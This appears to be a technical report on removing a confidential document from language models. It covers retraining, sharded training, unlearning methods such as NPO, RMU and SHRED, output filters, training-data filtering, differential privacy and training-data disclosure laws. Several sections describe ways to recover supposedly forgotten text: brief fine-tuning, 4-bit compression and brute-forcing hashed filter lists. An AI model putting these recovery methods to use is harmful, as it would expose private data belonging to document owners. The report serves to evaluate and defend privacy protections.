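A model that meets this standard may confidently give wrong answers. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of a model when an invented author was born. The true date was 9 June 1951, and the version that had never learned about the author answered 12 August 1971. Of the six versions that had been through unlearning, two still gave the true date, two gave wrong dates, one refused to answer and one repeated a fragment of Cyrillic text about 60 times. The refusal keeps the date secret but doesn't meet the standard, and the questioner may infer from it that there is something to find.

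For the invented contract, unlearning should remove the unusual delivery terms but leave the model able to write a standard confidentiality clause.

### Retraining without the document

To retrain a model, the developer deletes every copy of the document from the training data, starts again with random parameters and repeats the whole training run. Deleting one copy of the invented contract could leave three others. The developer also has to check any training text written by its older models, since those models may have repeated the contract. To prove the document was removed, the developer's records should show exactly what the new training data contained and how the developer searched it.

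The cost is mostly computing time. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train all the Hubble models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so each 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens would have taken about 62,000 chip-hours. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 30 times as long, or about 1.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $4 million. It would take 10,000 chips about eight days.

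A large developer could afford to retrain a small model to remove a document, but probably not for every removal request. The leading commercial models are far larger, so retraining them costs more. A developer can spread the cost by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them, but the old model stays in use in the meantime.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that takes less computation than retraining from scratch in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works only if the developer sets it up before training. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice. The finished system combines the models' answers.

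To remove a document, the developer finds the shard that contains it, returns to the copy saved before the document's slice, and repeats the training from there. With ten shards and ten slices that each cost the same to train, removing one document costs on average

1/10 × 11/20 = 5.5%

of a full retraining. As with full retraining, the proof is in the records, which have to show which shard and slice held the document.

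Duplicates make removal more expensive. If the four copies of the invented contract went into ten shards at random, they would affect an average of

10 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 3.4 shards.

The developer could reduce this by putting near-copies in the same shard. A bigger problem for language models is that each model learns from only a tenth of the data, and the system has to run ten models to produce one answer. The method suits small models that sort things into categories better than it suits large chatbots.

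### Three ways to adjust a finished model

Approximate unlearning trains the existing model a little further. This can take hours instead of weeks, but it doesn't guarantee that the result matches a model trained without the document.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the real continuation *y* after the opening *x*. Ordinary training raises this probability. For gradient ascent, the developer feeds in passages from the forget set, calculates which small changes to the parameters would make the real wording less probable, applies them and repeats. The loss, the quantity that the procedure tries to make as small as possible, is

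L(GA) = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set.

This loss has no minimum. It is −4.6 when the probability is 1% and −9.2 when it is 0.01%, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The procedure therefore keeps changing the model just as strongly after it has stopped producing the text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model's general ability soon collapsed and its output turned to gibberish.

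**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It compares the current model with the original one:

r = π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x),

L(NPO) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + rᵝ) over the forget set.

Here π₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The ratio *r* starts at 1 and falls as the text becomes less probable. This loss can't go below zero, and each push is as strong as in gradient ascent multiplied by

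2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ).

If β is 1, the multiplier starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as before, and drops to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. The procedure therefore slows down once the text has become much less probable. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and the method is almost the same as gradient ascent. Developers often combine either method with ordinary training on the retain set to protect the model's other knowledge.

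**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers for the next layer to use. RMU trains the model so that a chosen layer produces meaningless numbers for the forget set and its usual numbers for other text. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the meaningless target is a random direction *u* multiplied by a constant *c*. The loss is

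L(RMU) = average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set.

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's output for the text *x* in the model being changed, and h₀(x) is its output in the original model. ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and α sets how much weight to give the retain set. The later layers then receive numbers that no longer help them predict the document. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer chooses the layer and the constant by trial and error. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that *c* should be larger than the usual size of the layer's output for the forget set.

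### From TOFU and MUSE to Hubble

Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, shaped early research. For TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Training a comparison model without those authors takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU data. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter text, and tests separately for wording, facts and signs that the text was in the training data.

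The results are hard to compare because researchers didn't apply the same methods and measures to every benchmark, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) points out. TOFU and MUSE also add the text by fine-tuning, whereas a crawled contract would usually enter a model during pretraining.

Wei and colleagues used their Hubble models for a test closer to the contract's situation. They took the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and chose book passages and biographies that each appeared 256 times in the pretraining data. They then tried to remove half of these texts and keep the other half, using three methods with many settings of each. Two of the methods, RMU and one other, alter the model's internal representations. The third, SatImp, gives some tokens more weight than others.

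None of the three methods reached the target, which was to match the model without the inserted texts on the half to be forgotten and the original model on everything else. All three weakened the model's memorization of the texts they were meant to remove, but also of similar texts they were meant to keep. SatImp came closest to the target. Using the texts to be kept as the retain set didn't solve the problem, and it made the other two methods perform worse.

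Hu and colleagues later used Hubble's biographies to test a new method, SHRED. It finds the tokens in a document that are hardest for the model to predict, such as names and dates. It then trains the model to make those tokens less probable while keeping its original predictions at the other positions. The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a biography matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

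| Model | Match with the original text |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 |
| Never trained on the biographies | 0.119 |
| After NPO | 0.964 |
| After RMU | 0.850 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.394 |
| After SHRED | 0.113 |

SHRED also left the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, nearly unchanged. This is the best published result for text that a model learned in pretraining, but MMLU wouldn't detect the problem that Wei and colleagues found, because it has no questions about neighbouring biographies. On MUSE's news articles, SHRED lowered the model's score from 0.552 to 0.389 on knowledge that the model should have kept.

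Both studies used text that the models had memorised very well. Unlearning is harder to judge when the original model barely reproduces the text, as would probably be true of the invented contract. Hu and colleagues had this problem with Hubble's obscure books, where the original model scored 0.197 and the model that had never seen the passages scored 0.169. The gap is so small that a good unlearning method and a useless one get nearly the same score.

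### Text that returns after further training

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can try to recover the unlearned text. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 variants of unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on personal details from the Enron emails. They used each method to remove a fifth of the details, then asked the model for those details in three ways. The table shows the share it supplied.

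| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on 50 examples | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Never fine-tuned on the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| After NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| After RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

All three methods appeared to work when the models were asked direct questions, but after brief fine-tuning, the models treated with gradient ascent and NPO supplied most of the details again. The comparison model, which had never been fine-tuned on the emails, reached 13.1%, which shows how much an attacker could get by guessing or from the examples alone. The comparison isn't exact, because some models went through the 50 examples ten times and others three times. That difference can't explain the NPO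 result, though, since the NPO model and the comparison model both went through them three times.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models layer by layer. Most methods had mainly changed the final layers, so much of the information probably remained in the earlier ones. RMU was much more robust, but it lowered the model's score on other questions by more than two thirds.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on TOFU, fine-tuning each model on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions and answers. The probability that the model gave to the correct answers rose by 0.05 in the model that had never learned about the authors, 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU. RMU therefore resisted recovery worst in this test, though it had resisted best in Chen and colleagues' test. This is probably because Chen and colleagues applied it much more strongly, as the amount of damage it did in their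 test suggests.

These attacks need some genuine examples. Li and colleagues used examples written by the model itself to recover email addresses that had faded from its memory, but their method worked much less well after NPO. Recovering the contract would therefore be harder for a stranger who had none of it than for a competitor who already had several pages.

### Text that returns after compression

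Developers often quantise a model, storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, there are only 16 possible values, so the program rounds each parameter to the nearest one. Suppose the permitted values are 0.10 apart, and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.30, so quantisation undoes the change.

*QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that forgotten content returned when the model was compressed to 4 bits but not to 8, where the permitted values are much closer together. None of the seven combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit compression. A developer could therefore pass an audit with the full model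 and then sell a compressed version that leaks the forgotten content.

This failure looks easier to fix than recovery by fine-tuning. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains the model so that small changes to its parameters don't bring the text back, and reports much better results after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces a method called MASC and tests it on MUSE. After 4-bit compression, the score for reproducing the wording of the news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for knowledge of their facts rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

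MASC's wording scores are too low. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a model never trained on the articles scored 20.8, because some words match by chance. If a model's output matches a document's wording less than that of a model never trained on it, a careful tester may be able to tell that somebody tried to remove the document.

### Paraphrases and neighbouring knowledge

After a method suppresses a document's wording, the model can still reveal its facts, and a model that no longer answers one form of question may still answer another. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a method that trains the model to prefer a harmless alternative answer cut direct disclosure to zero, but the model still supplied 30.6% of the details when the prompt contained a few examples of the expected answers. One version of SHRED makes only the memorised token less probable, while a second also makes its likely substitutes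 less probable to prevent the model from rewording the answer.

The forget set matters as much as the method. If it contains the contract itself but not the reports that state its price, training on the retain set may even reinforce the model's knowledge of the price, which the method is meant to remove.

Removal can also affect information it wasn't meant to target. Gradient ascent on a fifth of the Enron details reduced direct disclosure of the other four fifths by just as much. That helps if all the details are private, but the same effect could damage a model's knowledge of public contracts. The spread depended on whether training on two items changed the model's parameters in similar directions, which a document's owner can't see. Chen and colleagues couldn't predict the spread from who had emailed whom.

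Repeated requests add to the damage. When Hu and colleagues made a model forget TOFU authors in three rounds, NPO and RMU each reduced its general score by about 0.15, and SHRED by 0.08. A developer with thousands of requests would do better to combine them or save them for the next full training run.

### When removing one address exposes another

Even exact unlearning can harm someone else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text with email addresses from the Enron collection inserted once each. They gave the model 25,000 fixed prompts and recorded every inserted address it produced.

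They then deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The researchers deleted these too and repeated the process. It took four rounds before the same prompts yielded no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Training involves some randomness, so a second model might produce different addresses even without a deletion. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five new models on the full data. The models trained after a deletion exposed more new addresses than these did in every comparison. The newly exposed addresses had been nearly as predictable to the first model as the ones it produced, which suggests that it had been close to producing them when prompted.

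The researchers retrained only the fine-tuning stage and didn't test whether approximate unlearning has the same effect. They used short, similar items that may compete with one another, so the result may not apply to a single contract. The result matters more for a hospital or company that removes only some people's records. After any removal, the developer should retest the remaining records.

### Conditions that favour unlearning

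Unlearning works best when the developer knows exactly what to remove, the model clearly reproduces it, and outsiders can't fine-tune the model. A company that has fine-tuned its own model on a known collection is in a good position to use unlearning, and can often repeat the fine-tuning without the document instead.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences on models fine-tuned on German medical records and invented financial documents. The team applied UnDial, an unlearning method, to 20% to 40% of the names and tested the models on other names. UnDial and another method applied after training generally reduced leaks more consistently than defences applied during training, with less harm to the model's performance. Both worked particularly well when an attacker repeated a question many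 times. But the results depended on which names the developer chose to unlearn, and on one set of hospital records, adding random noise during training prevented more leaks.

Removing a document is less likely to work when anyone can download the model. Users can fine-tune or compress the model and try repeatedly to recover the document, and people who already have the old version can keep using it.

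### Blocking the text with a filter

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks anything that matches a listed text. The model doesn't change. Filters are cheap and fast, and the developer can show that one works by running prompts that used to produce the document.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The incident showed that a filter can hide text a model can still generate, but can also block harmless answers and draw attention to what it blocks.

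For a chatbot that runs only on the developer's servers, a filter may be enough, because users can't switch it off and the developer can limit how many questions they ask. The filter has to cover every way of using the model, including the programming interface and any fine-tuned versions, and it has to catch more than exact copies. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked exact copying from the training data, and the model still produced close copies with small changes in style. A filter that looks for the contract's sentences would miss the contract's price if it appeared in a new sentence.

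A filter offers almost no protection when a model's weights are downloadable, because the user runs the software and can delete the filter. Publishing the filter may even expose the document, since the filter must store some form of the text it recognises.

The developer can store hashes instead of the text, but an ordinary hash doesn't always keep the text secret. Suppose a filter stores a hash of every run of 20 tokens in the 10,000-token contract, or 9,981 hashes in all. Somebody who obtains the hashes and can guess 19 tokens in a row, perhaps from a standard opening, can try every possible next token until a hash matches, then move along one token and repeat. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering the whole contract would take at most about a billion attempts, which an ordinary computer could finish in minutes.

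Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, as long as the key stays on the developer's servers. A user could still confirm a guess by asking the chatbot to repeat the contract's wording with different prices and seeing which one it blocks. The developer can reduce this risk by blocking only long passages, but the chatbot can then reveal short facts.

### Waiting for the next model

Developers replace their models often, so a developer may leave the document out of the next training run, which adds almost nothing to the cost of that run. This may be the most sensible choice for a model that hardly reproduces the document, especially if a filter keeps the text out of the old model's output in the meantime.

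Developers sometimes make a new model by training an old one further, and the new model inherits what the old one memorised, so a new version number doesn't prove that the developer trained from scratch. The developer's next crawl may also collect the document again from a site that still has it. The owner needs confirmation that the developer trained the new model from scratch and searched the new data for the document's wording as well as its web address.

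### Questions for a developer

There seems to be no public report of a developer removing a particular confidential document from a deployed commercial model by unlearning. The best-known attempt to remove a named text is a research demonstration, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft trained a Llama 2 model on versions of the Harry Potter books with generic substitutes for the distinctive details. When Chen and colleagues tried this method on the Enron details, direct disclosure fell to 1.6%, but disclosure rose to 22.7% when the prompt included examples and to 66.7% after fine-tuning.

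Anyone who receives a claim of removal should therefore ask:

1. **What did the developer change?** Retraining, further training and a filter need different evidence. The answer should name every version affected, including fine-tuned and compressed ones.
2. **Which texts did it remove?** The list should include known copies on other sites, and reports that repeat the confidential facts.
3. **What could the model reproduce beforehand?** If it produced nothing from the invented contract before the change, producing nothing afterwards is no evidence of removal.
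4. **What was the comparison?** The best is a model trained in the same way without the document. Failing that, the developer should compare the document with similar texts that were never online.
5. **Does the text return after compression?** *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, recommends recording the compression program and its settings, because different programs can give different results.
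6. **Does it return after further training?** The tester should use related material but keep the test questions and answers out of it. Otherwise, the training may simply teach the model the answers.
7. **What else changed?** The developer should test similar documents that it meant to keep, and check whether the model now discloses other people's details.
8. **Where are the old weights?** The developer may still have them for research, other companies may be running them, and anybody may have downloaded them.
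9. **If there is a filter, what does it store?** The developer should say who can read the list and any key, and which products the filter doesn't cover.
10. **Can an outsider repeat the tests?** An independent tester needs access to the original and the changed model, under terms that keep the document confidential.

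## Filtering data and recording its origin before training

Leaving a document out of the training data is easier and more reliable than removing it from a finished model. The dataset curator and the model developer could leave it out, but they handle billions of documents and usually don't know that one of them is confidential. They can filter the data and train models in ways that reduce memorisation. If a document gets through anyway, its owner depends on the records the curator and developer kept.

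### Why filters miss confidential prose

Access keys and passport numbers follow patterns that a program can search for. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, includes two check digits calculated from the rest, so a program can reject about 99% of the random strings that look like one. A confidential draft contract has no such pattern to distinguish it from other contracts, including the many that governments publish on purpose.

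Suppose that 100 documents in a million are confidential, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

0.95 × 100 = 95 confidential documents and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the detector's flags is correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in every 10,500 harmless documents.

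Whether this matters depends on what the curator does with the flags. Checking each flagged document by hand for one minute would take 168 hours per million documents screened, or about 1.6 million hours for a corpus the size of Dolma 3. It would also let strangers read confidential documents. Deleting everything flagged would remove only 1% of the corpus, a small loss for a team that already discards 96% of what it extracts.

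Nobody is likely to build such a good detector. A developer would need thousands of known leaked contracts to train it on, and it would probably learn to recognise contracts in general. If the developer deleted all contracts from the training data, a model trained on the rest would know little about them.

Even pattern-matching detectors can be unreliable. Subramani and colleagues' phone number detector was correct about a fifth of the time, and the earlier detector they compared it with was almost never correct. That earlier detector belonged to a set that the makers of Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, had used to filter personal information.

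*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the Swiss team behind the Apertus models used pattern detectors to find email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs. The team replaced each match with a placeholder, so a false alarm removed only a few characters instead of a whole document. It did not apply this step to mathematical text or to code, which can contain programmers' access keys, because false alarms are common in both.

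A filter can create a new risk if the curator publishes its results. CommonPool, for example, includes the position of each face to be blurred. Hong and colleagues point out that users can switch the blurring off and use the same positions to extract the faces.

### Excluding sites and honouring later opt-outs

Curators can exclude whole sites that often carry leaked material, such as paste sites, where people post text anonymously. Curators then don't have to judge individual documents, but they lose everything else on those sites. This also wouldn't exclude the invented contract on the company's own website, because a manufacturer's site is an ordinary source of training text.

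A curator can also apply site owners' current robots.txt rules to old crawls. The Apertus team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web datasets, and took the top million English and top million non-English domains. In January 2025 it fetched the robots.txt file of every domain it could still reach. If a site now blocked AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked content from all its crawl data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

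The method gives the owner of an exposed document another chance to keep it out of training data after a crawler has copied it. If the invented company blocks AI crawlers from its whole site today, a developer who follows the Apertus recipe will drop the copy that an earlier crawl took from the site. But a small manufacturer may not be among the two million domains. The team also treated a missing or unreachable robots.txt file as permission, so a company that has closed its website gets no protection. And the invented company doesn't control the robots.txt files of the three mirrors.

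*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of filtering the images in MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with pictures. Dropping sites that had opted out removed about 2% of the images. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt rules the team had on file would have removed about 96%. The team dropped the opted-out sites and kept the rest, including those whose wishes it didn't know. It could not apply opt-outs to datasets that no longer recorded which page an image came from, and it now prefers text sources that keep the original addresses.

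*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) concludes that developers can currently train capable models without data from sites that opt out. The experiments used models small enough for a university budget, and any loss in capability may grow as more sites opt out. The method is also an imprecise way to remove confidential documents, because it discards a great deal of ordinary published text along with any exposed files on those sites.

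### Checking whether a page is still online

Owners usually take an exposed file down once they find it. A curator could request every address again just before training and drop any pages that are no longer available. CommonPool works a little like this, since each user downloads a new copy of the images.

But harmless pages disappear too. Within two years, 21.4% of CommonPool's links had failed. Requesting all 9.7 billion documents in a corpus like Dolma 3 would also take more than four times as many fetches as one of Common Crawl's monthly crawls.

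Rechecking only the documents that a detector has flagged would be more practical. Suppose that owners have taken down 90% of the confidential documents in the earlier example, and that a fifth of the harmless ones have gone offline for ordinary reasons. Of the 10,094 flagged documents, about 86 confidential and 2,000 harmless ones would no longer be online. About 4% of these missing documents would be confidential, compared with 1% of all the flagged ones. The curator could delete all 2,086 and lose only 0.2% of the corpus.

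A recheck misses a document if a copy is still online elsewhere. In the invented example, the contract's own address would fail the check, but a copy from the third mirror, whose operator never replied, would pass.

### Training so that the model memorises less

Deduplication reduces how often a model trains on a document, but it leaves one copy in the corpus. It helps most when a leaked report has hundreds of copies. It would cut the invented contract from four copies to one, but Hubble's models didn't reproduce even passages with four copies. A developer can undo the benefit by repeating its best documents later, as the Olmo team did.

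Other methods change the training itself. The Apertus team used the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation. In ordinary training, the program adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The Goldfish loss is

average of −log p over the tokens that the program keeps.

The program drops about one token in 50, chosen by a hash of the 50 tokens before it. When the same passage appears again, the program drops the same tokens, so the model never learns them from that passage. If the model later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each dropped token, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

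Suppose a model has perfectly memorised every token it trained on and guesses half of the dropped ones correctly. It would get 99% of tokens right on average, which is enough to recite 61% of 50-token passages but only 0.7% of 500-token passages. Short secrets get the least protection. If an account number takes up four tokens, the program has a 92% chance of dropping none of them.

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model 500 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 it generated with the original. The score was the share of the original's tokens that the output contained in the same order, with gaps allowed. It was 0.178 for passages the model had never seen and only 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times.

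Dilution may explain part of this. Scaled by corpus size, 128 copies in Apertus's 15 trillion tokens equal 0.85 copies in Hubble's 100 billion, and Hubble's models didn't recite passages that rare even with ordinary training. Apertus's larger model should need fewer copies to recite a passage, but the test is still weaker evidence for the Goldfish loss than one would expect from 128 copies.

The method can also fail when a text appears on the web in slightly different versions. The model reproduced 22 of 10,672 planted passages with a score of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works that appear all over the web, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. An extra line break changes the hash, so the program drops different tokens in each version, and the model learns from one version the tokens dropped from another. Mirrors of a contract could cause the same problem if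 extraction software broke their lines differently. A new header would do less harm because it would affect only the hashes for the next 50 tokens.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed a more selective method for fine-tuning, called TRAP. The developer splits the documents into two halves and trains a reference model on one. It then trains the model it will release on the other half, adding a penalty for each token:

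penalty = w × max(0, log p − log q).

Here p is the probability that the released model gives to the correct token, q is the probability that the reference model gives to the same token, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If both halves contain the same pattern, such as the usual wording of a contract, p and q rise together and the penalty stays near zero. If only one document contains a price, p rises alone and the penalty pushes it back down.

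In tests on student essays and medical cases, TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance, while the Goldfish loss hardly helped. However, the released model learns from only half the data, and the researchers tested TRAP only in fine-tuning, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. TRAP also relies on each secret being in only one half. If a developer assigned the contract's four copies to halves at random, there would be a 7 in 8 chance that both halves got at least one, and the reference model would then learn the price as well.

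### Differential privacy

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one piece of data, and let S be any set of possible results. Training is differentially private if

P(D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ gives a result in S) + δ.

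The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference the extra data can make. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

To limit the influence of any single document, the training program calculates separately how each piece of text would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, and then adds random noise, which hides most of the influence that an unusual document still has.

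Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, on the dataset behind its earlier Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one piece of text can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ. If a model trained without the text has a one in a billion chance of guessing a nine-digit account number, a model trained with it has a chance of at most about 7.5 in a billion.

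The guarantee also limits membership inference. A test that wrongly flags 1% of texts outside the training data can detect at most about 7.4% of the texts in it. If the owner thought there was a 10% chance that the model was trained on a document, a positive result could raise that estimate to at most 45%.

However, the limit applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the invented contract fills about ten sequences. For ten sequences the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to be a practical limit. Sinha and colleagues warn that repeated sequences count separately, so copies also weaken the limit. Their training data included some documents up to seven times. For a single clause that appears four times in the data, the factor is e⁸, or about 3,000.

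These are worst cases, and the actual leakage seems to be much smaller. The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, and it never produced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with reproduced some of the samples.

The cost is a much less capable model. The table gives scores out of 100 on three standard tests.

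| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019. The comparison with Gemma 3 makes the loss in performance from privacy look somewhat larger than it is, because Gemma 3 was also trained on newer data with a newer method.

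*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a further drawback. The researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI products and topics that were mostly too new to be in the original model's training data. They had each version of the model write articles on those topics and used a program to check the claims against Wikipedia.

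| Training | Claims that Wikipedia supported |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% |

At the stricter setting, the model did no better than one that had never seen the articles. It made up facts in place of those it had failed to learn. VaultGemma also stated more false facts than ordinary Gemma models. The researchers found that a fact had to recur several times in the data before a privately trained model learned it.

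The owner of a confidential contract would want a model not to learn a price that appears only in that document, but a hospital might need its model to know about a rare disease. Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of rare information, so it is most attractive to developers who are fine-tuning on sensitive records and can accept weaker performance. If it is used only in fine-tuning, it doesn't protect information the model memorised in pretraining.

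### What a provenance record needs

Some confidential documents will get past every filter. When an owner asks whether their document was used, the developer can answer only if it kept a provenance record, which lists where each part of a dataset came from and what the curator did to it. The table shows what a useful record might contain for the invented contract, assuming a crawler copied it from the second mirror.

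| Entry | Example | Why the owner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The PDF's full address on the second mirror | A domain name alone doesn't identify the file |
| Fetch date | 15 January 2026 | Shows which version was online, and which exposure led to the copy |
| Content hash | One for the PDF, one for the extracted text | Finds the same file under another address |
| Filters passed | Length, language, quality, personal data | Shows whether the text stayed in, and what a filter removed from it |
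| Duplicates | Addresses of the copies the curator dropped | Lets a search for any of the four addresses succeed |
| Dataset version | Version 2.1, two repetitions | Separates the release that contains the contract from later ones |
| Models trained | Names and versions, including fine-tuned ones | Connects the dataset to products |

Curators easily lose the list of duplicates, because deduplication normally throws away the dropped copies along with their addresses.

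Changing one character produces a completely different hash, so the record should also include hashes of short overlapping passages, or the developer should keep the text in a searchable index.

At 200 bytes per document, the basic record would need about 2 terabytes for 9.7 billion documents, compared with 52 terabytes for the full-text index that Barmina and colleagues built. The developer should keep the entry after deleting the document, so that it can recognise the same file when the next crawl collects it again.

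### Open data and public summaries

An outsider doesn't need to ask for the record if the developer publishes everything. The Allen Institute does this for Olmo, so anyone with enough storage can search the whole corpus for a sentence from a contract. The Apertus team publishes a spreadsheet listing the version and licence of every dataset it used, so others can assemble the same data. Openness has a drawback for the document's owner, though, because competitors can run the same search and read the result.

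The EU and California require much less. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". For scraped websites, developers using the template list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%, but don't have to list individual pages.

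The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

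California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of these topics, including the sources, the collection dates, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted works.

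Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds. It also argues that the data it collected from others is now its trade secret, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and did not rule the law constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force in the meantime.

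The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs such laws because large companies control what everyone else can learn about their systems. That is a good argument for publishing summaries, but the owner of a single file can learn little from them. Suppose a summary lists the invented company's domain, and the developer collected 65 of the 2,000 files on the company's website. If every file was equally likely to be collected, the chance that the contract was among them is about 3%. If the domain isn't listed, it may have supplied too little text to make the list. In either case, the developer may have taken the contract from a mirror.

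Collection dates are more useful, because they can rule a document out. If the developer stopped collecting data in June 2025 and the contract first went online that December, the dataset can't contain the contract.

| | What is public | Can it answer the question for one file? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | The full training corpus | Yes, by searching for the text | Voluntary |
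| EU summary | Types of data, main datasets and largest domains | No | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's AB 2013 | A general description of the datasets | No, except when the dates rule it out | In force, with an appeal pending |

A developer could answer the owner's question without publishing its corpus. The owner could send hashes of the document, and the developer could compare them with its records. The owner would still have to trust the answer unless an independent auditor could check the search. Neither law expressly requires developers to offer this.

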